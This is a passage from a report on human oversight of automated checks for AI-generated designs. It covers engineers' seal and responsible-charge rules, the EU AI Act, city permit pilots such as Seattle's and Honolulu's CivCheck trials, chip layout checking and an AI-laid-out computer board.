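When reviewers reject an automatic result, the office can use the rejection to improve its checks. Programmers often reject automatic results. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of 1,202 developers reported checking whether AI comments were valid, and 56% dismissed or flagged unhelpful ones. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents, compared with 56.5% of those from human reviewers.

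People sometimes reject good results for bad reasons, so an override doesn't prove that the program was wrong. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), 111 master's students and 14 professionals chose between fixes for security flaws. Some switched to the human-written fix after learning that a language model had written the one they had picked, regardless of its technical merit. But *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) found that ratings of code were biased by the author's job title and not by a label disclosing AI use. The two experiments differ in their tasks and participants, so they don't necessarily conflict. An office can avoid both biases by hiding who or what produced a design until the reviewer has judged it.

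Reviewers should record a reason each time they override an automatic result. For example, a plan checker who accepts a mechanical room that Solibri failed might write "technicians only". If the same reason appears on thirty plans, someone should add an exception for mechanical rooms to the formal rule. If the reason is "looks fine", someone should measure the room. Recording reasons might also make reviewers think harder. Wang and colleagues recorded every answer but didn't test for this effect.

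Before using the new rule, the office should run it on past designs with known faults to check that it still catches everything the old rule caught. Otherwise, the exception for mechanical rooms could let through a public corridor labelled "plant room".

The office may miss real problems if it tunes its checks to reviewers' habits. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) presents a tool that directs reviewers to parts of a code change based on the kinds of concern they already act on. This probably makes it pleasant to use, but if reviewers never act on comments about headroom, such a tool will stop pointing to headroom, and even a reviewer who would have cared won't see the low beam. Reviewers' habits are an incomplete guide to what matters. When GPT-4 reviewed the 240 code changes, about 40% of its extra comments pointed to real problems human reviewers hadn't raised.

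A high dismissal rate is also a poor reason to switch off a check. At the earlier threshold of 0.5%, a check is worth running if one flag in 200 is right. Reviewers would dismiss the other 199 and complain about them. Their complaints would be partly justified, because so many false alarms may teach them to dismiss the correct flag too. It is better to make each flag quicker to read or the rule more precise.

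Overrides also mostly reveal false alarms, because a fault the checks missed goes unnoticed if nobody reads the plan. If the office changes its rules only in response to overrides, nearly every change will make the checks more lenient. The office has to learn about missed faults from audits and from problems on site. It will find far fewer of these than dismissed flags, so each one deserves much more attention.

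## Who must approve a design and answer for it

A specific person may have to approve a design before anyone can build from it, even if the office has good checks and alert reviewers. In the United States that person is often a licensed engineer, who has to sign and seal the final drawings. The law places this duty on the engineer, so better checks don't reduce it.

### Responsible charge and the seal

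Each US state licenses its own engineers. The state boards belong to a national council, NCEES, which publishes model rules for them to adopt or adapt. The *Model Rules* (2022) allow engineers to seal only work that is within their competence and that they had in responsible charge. The council's model law defines responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision of engineering work, and the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) uses the same definition.

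The seal goes on final documents that a client or public agency receives. Drafts can go without one if they carry a large notice that they are preliminary and not for construction. An AI system can therefore generate thousands of candidates without an engineer's approval, and the duty arises only when somebody wants to use one. By then it may be too late to meet it, because the model rules set four conditions for responsible charge and two of them concern what happened earlier:

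1. The client asked the engineer, or the engineer's firm, to prepare the documents.
2. The engineer supervised the preparation and had input before the documents were complete.
3. The engineer reviewed the final documents.
4. The engineer had the authority to make any necessary changes, and made them.

The engineer has to meet all four and document doing so. Suppose a shop owner has an AI system design an extension and then pays an engineer to stamp the drawings. Sealing them would break the model rules, even if the extension were sound, because the owner never asked the engineer to prepare them.

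The rules also require each revision made after sealing to be described and dated. If a different engineer is responsible for the revision, that engineer must sign and seal it. A digital signature must become invalid if any data in the document changes. This check is crude, but it catches even edits that seem too small to mention.

### Sealing a design after reading only the flagged parts

Suppose an AI system designs the steel frame of an office building with 400 connections. Automatic checks pass 380 and flag 20, and an engineer studies those 20. Can she seal the drawings?

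Under the model rules as written, the answer is probably no. The third condition requires her to review the final plans and makes no exception for parts that passed a check. Whether she meets the second depends on what she did earlier. She had input before the design was complete if she chose the structural system, set the loads and approved the formal rules, much as Tan did for the wing spar, but not if she received the design finished. NSPE holds that reading drawings after they are prepared, without involvement in the design, is not responsible charge.

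Some states go further. The Alabama Administrative Code requires engineers to exercise professional judgement in all engineering matters embodied in the design, which must include the 380 connections that nobody flagged. In its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), North Carolina's licensing board requires engineers to oversee all the data that goes into the AI and to be able to reproduce its output without any AI program. Taken literally, the second requirement is hard to meet for a design that came out of a long search. No engineer could repeat the search that produced the floating wind-turbine foundation, for example. But an engineer could recalculate the strength of the chosen foundation with ordinary software, which is presumably what the board wants.

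However, the model rules don't specify how closely an engineer has to look. Engineers have long sealed calculations from software without redoing the arithmetic. The engineer with the steel frame could go through all the drawings, work out how the loads reach the ground, read the calculated result for every connection, recalculate a few that passed and then study the 20. She would have reviewed the final plans, even though a program did most of the checking. She would avoid the routine calculations but still spend hours understanding the building. A licensing board might still disagree that this was enough, and her records of what she did would matter a good deal.

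Engineers can divide this responsibility. The model rules let two or more engineers seal the same drawings with a note identifying the subject each is responsible for, so a structural engineer doesn't have to check the wiring. Utah's law, which CounselStack reproduces, also lets engineers identify the portion they are responsible for and requires a thorough review of that portion. A review can be divided between a program and an engineer in a similar way, but the program has no licence and can't seal its share, so the engineer who seals the drawings is responsible for that share too.

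The model rules also cover engineers who take over someone else's work, for example by adapting a standard design to a new site. The new engineer must perform all the professional services, including developing a complete design file with calculations and research into the code, but doesn't have to redo non-professional work such as drafting. The rule doesn't mention AI, but if a board applied it to a finished AI design, the AI would have saved the firm little work beyond drafting.

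### Professional bodies on AI

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an opinion from NSPE's ethics board announced in September 2025 (NSPE, 2025), considers a similar case. An environmental engineer whose mentor had retired used unfamiliar AI tools to draft a report on a contaminant and to design changes to groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checked the report thoroughly but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

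The board concluded that using AI for the plans was not unethical in itself, but that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge of them. It found that the engineer had kept direction and control of the report, but criticised the engineer for uploading the client's private information without permission and leaving out technical citations. It found no general duty to tell the client about the use of AI unless the contract requires it, though it favoured openness when AI plays a large part.

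The two findings are a little hard to reconcile with NSPE's own definition. For both documents, the engineer supplied the information, let the AI produce a draft and reviewed it afterwards. The main difference was how carefully the engineer read the result. In practice, the board seems willing to accept a later review if it is thorough. The opinion doesn't settle the case of the steel frame, because no automatic checks had covered the plans, and such checks are good at catching misaligned dimensions. It is also only an ethics opinion, and licensing boards make their own decisions.

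Other bodies agree that AI is allowed and that the engineer stays responsible. A 2024 advisory from the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors treats AI as a tool and notes that the board's rules don't directly ban it. In Canada, the *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work*, issued in May 2026 by PEGNL, the engineering regulator for Newfoundland and Labrador, supports "responsible, transparent, and confident use" of AI. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Policy Statement 573*, adopted on 18 July 2024, gives a reason for keeping an engineer in charge, stating that AI cannot be held accountable and cannot replace an engineer's training, experience and judgement.

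NCEES adopted its own statement in August 2025, and the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent it to engineers in the state on 23 January 2026. The board's letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), states that the NCEES statement is not Idaho law. NCEES asks engineers to independently check AI outputs before using them, and to oversee and validate "all critical processes". The word "critical" may allow a lighter review of routine parts. The statement doesn't define it, so an office would have to, perhaps with risk classes like those that aviation regulators use.

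Engineering boards already discipline people who misrepresent who was in charge of the work. In January 2026 the Oklahoma board heard a case about a firm that told clients and permit authorities its plans were prepared under lawful responsible charge. A former employee told the board that the plans were not his work and that he had not authorised them. The board concluded that the firm's claim was false and that the respondents had offered or performed engineering services without a current licence. The same reasoning would apply to a firm whose plans came from software, however good, if no engineer had directed the work.

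### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its main oversight duty on the company that supplies the AI. Article 14 requires suppliers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware that they may over-rely on it, override it and stop it. Apart from a special rule for biometric identification, the article doesn't require a person to approve each output, so a supplier could comply and still sell a system that releases most designs without human review.

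Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts. The amendment also added machinery to the products, such as cars and aircraft, to which Article 14 doesn't apply directly. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, and these should apply by 2 August 2028.

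Most design tools seem to fall outside the high-risk class. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set two conditions for AI in regulated products. The AI must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product must be of a kind that an outside body must assess. A safety component has to be part of the product. AI that controls a lift's doors can qualify, because a malfunction could injure someone. AI that designed the lift's brackets probably doesn't qualify, because it is not part of the lift, even though a weak bracket could also injure someone.

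This is an inference, since the draft guidelines don't discuss design software. They do cover software updates and remote services, so a tool that kept adjusting the lift's speed limits after installation might well count as high-risk.

The list of sensitive uses covers eight areas, but not building design or permits. The closest area is critical infrastructure. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the draft includes only AI that directly protects infrastructure in operation, such as a system that recognises heavy objects on vulnerable bridges, and excludes tools that merely optimise performance or cost. AI that sizes the beams of a new bridge is probably excluded too, because it doesn't operate the bridge.

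Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a tool out of the high-risk class. Cuatrecasas reports the Commission's view that only the system's intended purpose matters. The EU therefore gives engineers some help overseeing a lift's door controller, but probably none overseeing the program that designed the lift. National building law and professional rules still determine who must approve the design.

### Permits without individual review

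A building official who relies on an automatic check faces less legal risk than the engineer who sealed the plans. Most US states and cities base their rules on the International Building Code, which requires the official to examine the plans or have them examined. The code also protects officials from personal liability for what they do in good faith and without malice. A permit does not approve any violation of the code, so if a program misses a stair that is too narrow, the owner still has to correct it. The official will seldom have to pay for the mistake, though good faith would be harder to argue if the official knew that the program did not check handrails. States differ on whether an injured person can sue the city itself.

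It is somewhat unclear whether a program's examination satisfies the duty to have plans examined. A 2022 California law settles this for home solar systems of up to 38.4 kilowatts. It requires most cities and counties, except the smallest, to adopt an online system that checks applications for code compliance and lets them issue permits immediately. An inspector still has to approve the finished installation.

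These conditions suit solar panels better than most other construction. The systems are very similar, and an inspector can see most of the work on the roof and beside the electrical panel. In a concrete frame, the concrete hides the steel bars, and an inspector on site may be unable to see a design mistake at any stage.

In New York City, an architect or engineer can certify that plans comply with the law, and the buildings department can then approve them without a full examination. The department later audits some of these plans. The professional's signature replaces most of the city's review, so it matters a great deal whether the person who signed really examined the plans.

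### What a signature is worth

The best argument for a named approver is that a person can refuse to approve a design. If a program returns "fail", a manager can quickly switch it off or loosen its threshold, but can't lawfully seal the drawings without being an engineer who was in charge of them. The model rules also require engineers to notify their employer or client, and other authorities where appropriate, when someone overrules their judgement and endangers the public.

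A named approver also gives a licensing board someone to discipline. After the Hyatt Regency walkways collapsed, Missouri disciplined both the project engineer and Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the structural drawings. Gillum had not checked the connection that failed himself, but the court did not accept that as an excuse. An engineer who knows this has a strong reason to insist on enough time and better checks.

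The opposing argument is based on how little a signature proves. The Maryland Board for Professional Engineers' *ATTN*, a warning to the state's engineers, describes how someone misused three engineers' seals for services sold through an online freelance platform. The board recommends digital signatures, which would show who signed a file and whether it has changed, but not whether the engineer read it. Florida's engineering board (FBPE) warns that stamping drawings without meaningful oversight is a legal and ethical risk, which suggests that some engineers do it.

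AI makes this worse. An engineer who has to seal 40 AI-generated designs in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. If a fault gets through, the engineer may lose a licence over something nobody could have found in that time, while the manager who set the pace keeps his job. Threatening punishment doesn't give the engineer more time, and people over-rely on automatic results even after training and instructions. The engineer can refuse, but the firm may then find someone else to seal the designs.

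NSPE argues in a position statement that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. Licensed engineers would benefit from that, but the idea has merit. An engineer could take responsible charge of an automatic check and seal its formal rule, its test results and the range of designs it applies to. If the check measured stairs from wall to wall and ignored the handrail, that engineer would answer for the error. The engineer who sealed the building would still answer for where the stair comes down. The model rules already let engineers divide a set of drawings by subject, although nobody wrote them with checking software in mind.

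For designs that could kill someone, the case for a named approver is stronger, because removing the approver would not improve the 12-minute review and would leave nobody with the power to stop the design. But the approver needs evidence to support the signature. The model rules require engineers to document how they met the four conditions, and North Carolina also expects records of the data, the AI's outputs and the validation. The model rules on sealing don't limit how many designs an engineer may seal in a day. A board could begin by asking any engineer who seals 40 a day for the complete records of one design.

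## What building-permit trials have found

City permit offices have tried automatic checks on real building designs. People probably drew nearly all of these designs, so the results only partly carry over to AI-generated ones. Who drew the plan should make little difference to how much of a building code a program can check or how well it reads a drawing. But the faults will differ. Human applicants forget forms and leave the north arrow off the site plan, while an office can tell an AI system to include both. An AI system can also revise a plan and rerun the checks two hundred times, far more than an architect would.

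### How Seattle tested CivCheck

The best-documented trial ran in Seattle from March to October 2025. The City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report*, finished in June 2026, describes a program that applicants would use before submitting their plans. CivCheck's AI turns the contents of the PDF files into structured data, and the program then checks each item against fixed rules. The applicant corrects any problems it finds, then submits the plans for the normal review.

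Seattle's staff review each application in two stages. In intake screening, they check whether every document is present and complete, and in plan review, they check whether the design complies with the code. A typical small housing project goes through 2.6 rounds of intake screening and 3.7 rounds of plan review, and each round takes about a month.

The trial covered townhouses, single-family homes and backyard cottages, which fall under a simpler code than larger buildings. CivCheck's employees loaded applications that the city had already received. At least 14 city employees checked the results, but no applicant used the tool.

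### Missing documents

In the first test, CivCheck ran 34 completeness checks on 29 applications that had recently passed intake screening. The checks included whether the site plan was there, the forms were signed and each drawing showed its scale. Staff had logged 90 reasons for rejecting earlier versions of these applications.

| Staff's reasons for rejection | Number |
|---|---|
| CivCheck found the same problem | 48 |
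| A check covered the problem but missed it | 7 |
| No check covered the problem | 35 |
| Total | 90 |

The city reports that CivCheck caught 87% of the errors its checks covered (48 of 55). It caught 53% of all 90 errors, which is roughly the share of the staff's screening it could have replaced. If the applicants had fixed everything CivCheck found, staff would still have had 42 reasons for rejection, or about 1.5 per application.

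CivCheck also flagged a topographic survey, a map of the ground's heights, as required in four cases where staff had not. The usual rule required a survey in all four, but the screeners had used their discretion to waive it. One site had steep slopes, but the work was confined to an existing basement. The screener consulted the city's geotechnical team, which deals with soil and slopes, and they agreed that the work was unrelated to the slopes outside.

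CivCheck applied the rule correctly in these cases, but the exceptions depended on the staff's judgement. The city could add an exception for work inside an existing basement, but that would also cover digging the basement floor deeper, which might well affect the slope. Toronto, which is running a voluntary CivCheck pilot, handles exceptions more flexibly. According to the City of Toronto's *Building Permit Application Pre-Check*, the tool labels each item "likely compliant", "needs attention" or "not compliant", and applicants can explain why a requirement that needs attention does not apply to them. City staff still review the whole application afterwards.

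Completeness checks may help less with AI-generated applications, because an AI system can fill in forms and label drawings very reliably. But one of Seattle's checks looks for a geotechnical report, and an AI system could write a convincing one without anyone having tested the soil. A check that only confirms the report is there would pass it.

### Agreement with plan reviewers

The second test used 57 applications in plan review. CivCheck had 67 checks for these: 20 on zoning, 14 on fire and smoke, 18 on rooms, 13 on exit routes and two on structure. Seven of the checks dealt with stairs, including their width, headroom and handrails. Reviewers did their normal review first and then looked at CivCheck's 1,262 results. The city gives the percentages below, and the counts are calculated from them.

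| Result | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| CivCheck and the reviewer agreed | 91.7% | 1,157 |
| CivCheck passed an item that the reviewer wanted corrected (missed faults) | 6.4% | 81 |
| CivCheck failed an item that the reviewer approved (false alarms) | 1.9% | 24 |

CivCheck's agreement rate of about 92% includes the compliant items it correctly passed, and most items on most plans comply, so the rate doesn't show what share of faults it catches. That share depends on how many of the 1,262 items needed correcting, which the city does not state. The next table shows three possibilities, each consistent with the 81 missed faults and 24 false alarms.

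| Items that needed correcting | CivCheck caught | CivCheck's agreement with reviewers | Agreement of a program that passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19% | 91.7% | 92.1% |
| 200 | 60% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| 400 | 80% | 91.7% | 68.3% |

In the first row, a program that passed every item without looking would agree with the reviewers slightly more often than CivCheck did.

An appendix to the report suggests that the lower rows are closer to the truth. It lists 119 errors, and its percentages imply that they came from 12 zoning reviews and 18 reviews of structure and other building requirements. At that rate, the 57 applications would contain about 210 to 460 errors, depending on whether each went through one kind of review or both, and CivCheck would have caught roughly 60% to 80% of them. This is a rough estimate because the sample may not be typical, but catching that share of errors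 would still be useful to an applicant.

The city also gives a second, weaker measure of agreement, about 93%. Reviewers could send feedback when they thought CivCheck was wrong, and they did so on 86 of the 1,262 results. The city counted the other 1,176 as agreement. This spared reviewers from confirming every result, but silence can mean that a reviewer didn't look or didn't bother to report a mistake. The comparison with reviewers' final decisions found about 105 disagreements, so reviewers must have let at least 19 pass without comment.

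Even the 91.7% figure is measured against the reviewer's decision, so a narrow stair that both the tool and the reviewer overlooked counts as an agreement. The company also adjusted its checks during the trial to match the reviewers' interpretations, which improved the results. An office should tune a tool this way, but agreement with other reviewers on new applications could be lower.

### How much time the checks could save

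In its trial, Seattle modelled the time savings by working out how long past applications would have taken if applicants had fixed some errors before submitting. No application went through the city's permit process faster during the trial.

| | Actual | With the trial's checks | With much wider coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake screening, median days | 54.5 | 29 | 8 |
| Intake screening, average rounds | 2.55 | 1.75 | 1 |
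| Plan review, median days | 161 | 146 | 117 |
| Plan review, rounds of corrections | 3.72 | 3.39 | 2.72 |

The intake estimate is based on what CivCheck found in the 29 applications. Not counting the one round that every application needs, the average number of rounds fell from 1.55 to 0.75, or by about half. That fits with the tool having caught about half of the reasons for rejection. The possible 46-day saving in the city's recommendation comes from the last column, which assumes that a program can do every intake check.

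The plan-review estimate has a weaker basis. For the middle column, the city assumed that CivCheck would make one zoning review and one structural review unnecessary, and calculated the effect on past projects. Nobody tested whether the 67 checks would do that. The last column is based on the assumption that the checks would remove a whole round for every team.

All the estimates assume that applicants fix everything the tool finds, but they seem to leave out the time this takes. The actual figures include the days applicants spent making corrections between rounds, whereas the city doesn't count time spent on corrections before submission. Applicants would still save time, because they wouldn't have to wait weeks to hear about a missing signature, but probably less than the table suggests.

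Rule coverage limits the savings because a single missed fault can require another round of review. If a plan has six faults and the checks find five, the reviewer still has to send it back for the sixth, and the applicant waits about as long as before. The City of Seattle's *Can AI speed construction permitting in Seattle?* concludes from this that coverage matters as much as accuracy.

About six teams also review each plan in parallel, so each round lasts as long as the slowest team takes. If the zoning team takes ten days and the drainage team takes thirty, removing the zoning review would not get the applicant an answer any sooner. It would still save the zoning team time, but the city did not estimate how much.

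### Why Seattle chose completeness checks

The city decided to recommend a live pilot that checks only whether applications are complete, with applicants free to opt in. Completeness involves a fairly small set of requirements, so a program might eventually cover nearly all of them and remove whole rounds. Plan review involves thousands of requirements, some complex or subjective, and the city doesn't know what share a program could check. It also expected compliance checks to need careful explanation, because applicants might think a pass meant their design met the code.

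This cautious choice is probably right, but it puts off the more important question for AI-generated designs. Their paperwork is likely to be complete, so their faults will be in the design of the building itself.

Structural reviewers were more sceptical than their colleagues that AI could assess complex engineering. The trial gave them little reason to change their minds, because only two of the 67 checks were structural. Those two covered the design criteria and the drainage around the foundation, so neither would show whether a beam was strong enough. Some staff also thought that structural review caused the longest delays. If so, faster intake would do little to shorten the total time.

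Of the 13 reviewers who answered a survey, 11 agreed that CivCheck helps applicants submit more complete and compliant applications. Seven thought it would reduce the number of review rounds, and five were neutral. One reviewer wrote that CivCheck left more time for complicated code issues by quickly identifying common minor corrections.

In a focus group, however, staff worried that reviewers would look only at the items on a checklist. The trial couldn't show whether this happens, because reviewers finished their own review before they saw CivCheck's results, whereas in live use they would know from the start that a plan had passed. Staff suggested presenting the checklist as a test of completeness and reminding applicants that they must meet the whole code. That might correct applicants' misunderstanding, but it would do little for reviewers if, as earlier research found, instructions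 don't prevent over-reliance.

The city also interviewed 20 people outside the department, most of them architects, developers and designers. They liked the idea, but had seen only a prototype with no working AI and none of the compliance checks. One architect explained that drawings show only what is needed to prove compliance, and worried that the tool would report "I don't see it" about a project that obviously complies. Several wanted a person to be able to overrule the tool.

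### Honolulu's comparison

Honolulu has gone further with the same tool. It introduced CivCheck for housing in December 2025 and has required it since September for new houses, additions and alterations (Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting, *DPP to require CivCheck for eligible residential projects beginning Sept. 1*, 2026). A few months before the requirement began, the department offered a faster queue to applicants who chose to use it. The department's *DPP Launches Priority Review to fast-track permits using CivCheck* supported the offer with these averages.

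| | With CivCheck | Without CivCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Applications compared | 19 | 17 |
| Corrections per application | 7.7 | 23.5 |
| Review time | 32.5 days | 73 days |
| Rounds of plan review | 1.4 | 3.4 |

Unlike Seattle's savings, these figures come from applications that people submitted and the city reviewed. The differences are large, but they don't show how much CivCheck contributed, because applicants chose whether to use it, and those who did may have been more careful or had simpler projects. Only 19 of the more than 50 applications that used CivCheck had comparable data. If the others were missing because their reviews hadn't finished, the average leaves out the slowest cases.

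The local news site Civil Beat reported in June 2026 that it could not verify the city's figures, and that the official processing time starts only when an application leaves CivCheck. If an applicant spends three weeks correcting plans in the tool, those weeks are not counted. But applicants would have to spend almost six weeks there to cancel the whole 40.5-day difference, so some of the saving is probably real.

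Fewer corrections could also mean that reviewers checked the plans less carefully. Plans that complete the process now carry a CivCheck watermark, so reviewers know that a program has already checked them. To find out whether the plans are better or the reviews less thorough, the department could remove the watermark from a sample, mix in plans that never went through CivCheck, and have a second group of reviewers check them all.

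Citywide results are even harder to attribute. Civil Beat calculated that the median wait for a new building permit was two and a half months from August 2025 to April 2026, down from four months in the same period a year earlier. But Honolulu had replaced its permit system in August, four months before CivCheck arrived, and the tool had only about 130 registered users. CivCheck did not yet handle commercial permits, and the median wait for a commercial building rose from 85 days to about four months.

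By September the backlog was growing. Caires (2026), in *Honolulu building permit backlog grows despite AI processing tools*, reports that applications had risen 34% since the city launched the new system. The requirement to use CivCheck was then only three weeks old, so the growing backlog is little evidence of whether it works. But a rise that large can easily outweigh the time saved on each application. If reviewers needed 20% less time for each application but received 34% more of them, their total work would still rise by about 7%. AI systems that draw plans could increase the number of applications by much more than 34%.

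### Replays, targets and promises

Other cities have published numbers that do not measure what happened to live applications. Bellevue, near Seattle, tested a tool made by the company Govstream.ai on 276 residential permits from 2025. The City of Bellevue's *Transforming Bellevue’s Permitting System* (2026) includes the company's case study, which reports that the share of first submissions that were complete rose "from 22% before Govstream.ai to 67% today". The 22% is the share among actual submissions, while the 67% is an estimate of what the share would have been if applicants had used the tool and supplied the documents it asked for.

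Small error rates add up over the documents in an application, as they do over the dimensions in a drawing. The tool correctly identified 96% of the required documents, yet a third of the applications would have been incomplete. For tree-removal permits, which presumably need fewer documents, the tool identified only 86% of the required ones, but 76% of the applications would have been complete. The tree-removal results came after three rounds of tuning, so the tool may do worse on new applications.

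Denver launched CivCheck in May 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Denver launches AI platform to boost permitting efficiency and housing development* (2026). The Denver Gazette (2026) reports that the city wants to accept 80% of applications on the first submission, up from 37%. Even if Denver reaches 80%, CivCheck may account for only part of the improvement. The television station Denver7 reports that the 37% is from 2025, before a new permitting office took a more focused approach. The city had also already made permits for houses and duplexes much faster.

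Clearer instructions alone can considerably raise first-time approvals. Seattle's drainage review team improved its procedures, guides and help videos, and the share of first reviews that ended in approval rose from 1% to more than 20%, according to the City of Seattle's *Modernizing Seattle’s Permitting Process*. A city that rewrites its requirements so that a program can check them will also make them easier for applicants to follow, and may then credit the program with improvements that came from the clearer requirements.

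Robert Peek, a Denver permitting official, told the Denver Gazette that other places had achieved "99% alignment with reviewer expectations" and cut reviewer time by up to 70%. The article lists Seattle among the cities that use such tools, but Seattle's trial found 91.7% agreement on compliance and did not measure reviewer time, so the figures must come from elsewhere. They are hard to interpret without knowing what counted as alignment.

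The gap between what was promised and what the tool can do is widest in Los Angeles, where the city and county use a program by the Australian company Archistar to help people rebuild after the fires of January 2025. In slides at a public workshop a year later, Archistar promised to cut permit times from 12 months to "instant" where a city allows fully automatic approval, or to one or two months with a single review. In the same presentation, LA County's *Rebuilding Together* (2026), county staff said the program could not check structural plans and calculations, energy documents, or mechanical, electrical and plumbing plans. LA County's *Rebuilding Together Using AI-Assisted Plan Check* (2026), from a second workshop in March, lists the same limits. Both presentations mention time savings, but neither gives a measured figure.

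Archistar's program suits some of the rebuilding rules well. Owners who replace a house with a similar one get simpler zoning rules, which allow the new building's height and footprint to exceed the old ones by up to 10%. A program can easily check these limits once it has read the plans and the records of the old house. It can't determine whether the new frame will withstand an earthquake, so a house that passes still needs an engineer's calculations and someone to review them.

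Everett, north of Seattle, planned its test more carefully. Its statement of work with Govstream.ai included a step to record existing intake times, resubmission rates and overall permit times. Staff then try the tool on realistic cases and flag wrong answers. A baseline from just before the launch will allow a fairer comparison than Denver's, though other changes in the same months could still distort it. Seattle DJC's *Everett expands AI tech test to speed housing permits* (November 2026) reported that the city was expanding the pilot.

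### Faults that remained after approval

None of these cities has published a count of the faults that got past both the program and the reviewers. Seattle's 81 missed faults are ones that CivCheck passed and a person caught, so they would not have reached the building site. Honolulu counted corrections, which are also faults that somebody found. To find the rest, a city would have to pay experts to read approved plans again or trace problems on site back to the drawings.

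A small audit would not be enough. Even if reviewers found no faults in any of Seattle's 57 plan-review applications, the true fault rate could still be 5%.

The trials also did not test approving designs without human review, the step that would save reviewers the most time. Staff in Seattle, Honolulu, Denver and Toronto still review every application, as building officials generally must, so the automation rate, as this report uses the term, is zero. If CivCheck misses a bedroom without an escape window, a plan checker may still catch it. Seattle's results give a rough idea of how many faults could get through if a city released plans after an automatic pass. CivCheck passed about 81 items that needed correcting in 57 applications, or about 1.4 per application, counting only faults that its 67 checks were supposed to find.

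## What chip, circuit-board and software practice shows

In the permit trials, a person still reviewed every application. Chip designers have relied on automatic layout checks for decades, and some software companies now release AI-written code that nobody has read. Circuit-board design falls in between, because AI can lay out a whole board but engineers still finish it.

### How factories check chip layouts

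A chip layout consists of billions of flat shapes in many layers, which the factory prints onto silicon. A wire that is too thin may break, and two wires that are too close may touch. Each factory therefore gives its customers a file of design rules, such as the minimum wire width and the minimum gap between wires. In design-rule checking, software runs this file directly on the layout, so nobody has to interpret rules written in prose first.

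Suppose the minimum gap is 40 nanometres. The program can widen every shape by 20 nanometres on each side and look for shapes that now overlap. If two shapes overlap, the gap between them was too small, and the program reports its location.

An engineer can waive a harmless violation, usually with the factory's agreement. For example, factories let designers pack memory cells more tightly than the ordinary rules allow, because the factories have already made and tested those exact cells. A waiver should cover only the shape that somebody examined. If an AI system later moves a wire next to the cell, the check should report the spot again.

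A mistake in one small cell appears everywhere the designer used that cell, so it can produce thousands of violations. Grouping violations by likely cause is a good job for AI, because a wrong grouping wastes some of the engineer's time but leaves every violation on the list. Letting AI grant waivers would be much riskier, because a wrong waiver removes a real fault from the list.

### Chips that pass and still need a redesign

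Factories don't normally make a layout with violations that nobody has waived, so nearly every manufactured chip has passed this check. Most still need a redesign. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents working on chips had first-silicon success, meaning the first manufactured version was good enough for production. In 2024 the figure was 14.4%. Harry Foster, who leads the study, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that it was 24% in the survey before that and had historically been around 30%.

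These chips can still fail when the layout rules are nearly perfect, because the rules cover only what the factory can make. A chip that adds incorrectly can pass all of them. Errors in logic and function remain a major cause of redesigns, but respondents also reported problems with firmware (the software built into a device), security, safety, power, clocks and timing. Many of these problems come from interactions between parts that may each work well alone.

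The exact size of the decline is uncertain. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a summary of the findings, gives a base of 320 people working on chips. If all of them answered the question, the true figure for such people could plausibly be from 3% to 8%, still well below 14.4%. But many of them worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are unusually complicated, and several may have described the same chip. In 2024 Siemens also changed how it recruited respondents, so the earlier fall from 24% to 14% may partly reflect who answered. The company also sells verification software, which gives it a reason to emphasise how hard verification has become.

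Still, the survey gives reason for caution about AI-generated chips. Krishna and colleagues and Cui and colleagues reported that AI agents can already design processor cores. A clean layout is the easier part of a design to check. Siemens EDA finds that engineers are also starting to use AI to write tests, analyse test coverage and find bugs. That should help, because verification takes about half of a project's time, but the model that designed the circuit shouldn't also write its tests.

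### A computer whose circuit boards AI laid out

In December 2025 the company Quilter published an unusually detailed account of an AI-designed computer. Quilter's system laid out two circuit boards with a total of 843 components and 5,141 pins. The smaller board, called the module, holds the processor and memory. The larger one, the baseboard, connects the module to a screen, a network and so on. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are Quilter's.

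Quilter's *Preparing an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) describes a computer that AI only partly designed. The circuit came from the chip company NXP, which publishes the full design of a similar computer. Quilter's engineers kept that circuit so that any failure would be due to the layout. They drew the board's outline, fixed the positions of connectors, buttons and mounting holes, and decided roughly where each group of components should go, for example keeping noisy power circuits away from sensitive ones. They also marked which wires carried high currents or fast signals.

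Quilter's *Compiling an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) shows that the system did much more on one board than on the other.

| | Baseboard | Module |
|---|---|---|
| Who placed the components | The system placed just over 500, within the engineers' plan | Engineers, who copied NXP's positions |
| Who routed the wires | The system | The system, after engineers had routed some of the hardest parts |
| Routing completed | 98.4% | 98.7% |
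| Computing time | 27 hours | 15 hours |
| Cleanup by engineers | 12 hours | 26.5 hours |
| Quoted time for a manual layout | 238 hours | 190 hours |

Engineers also chose which layout of the baseboard to build. One version had about 99% of its routing complete but needed wires so fine that fewer factories could make it. The engineers picked the 98.4% version, which even low-cost factories could make. A program that ranked layouts by completion alone would have chosen the 99% version.

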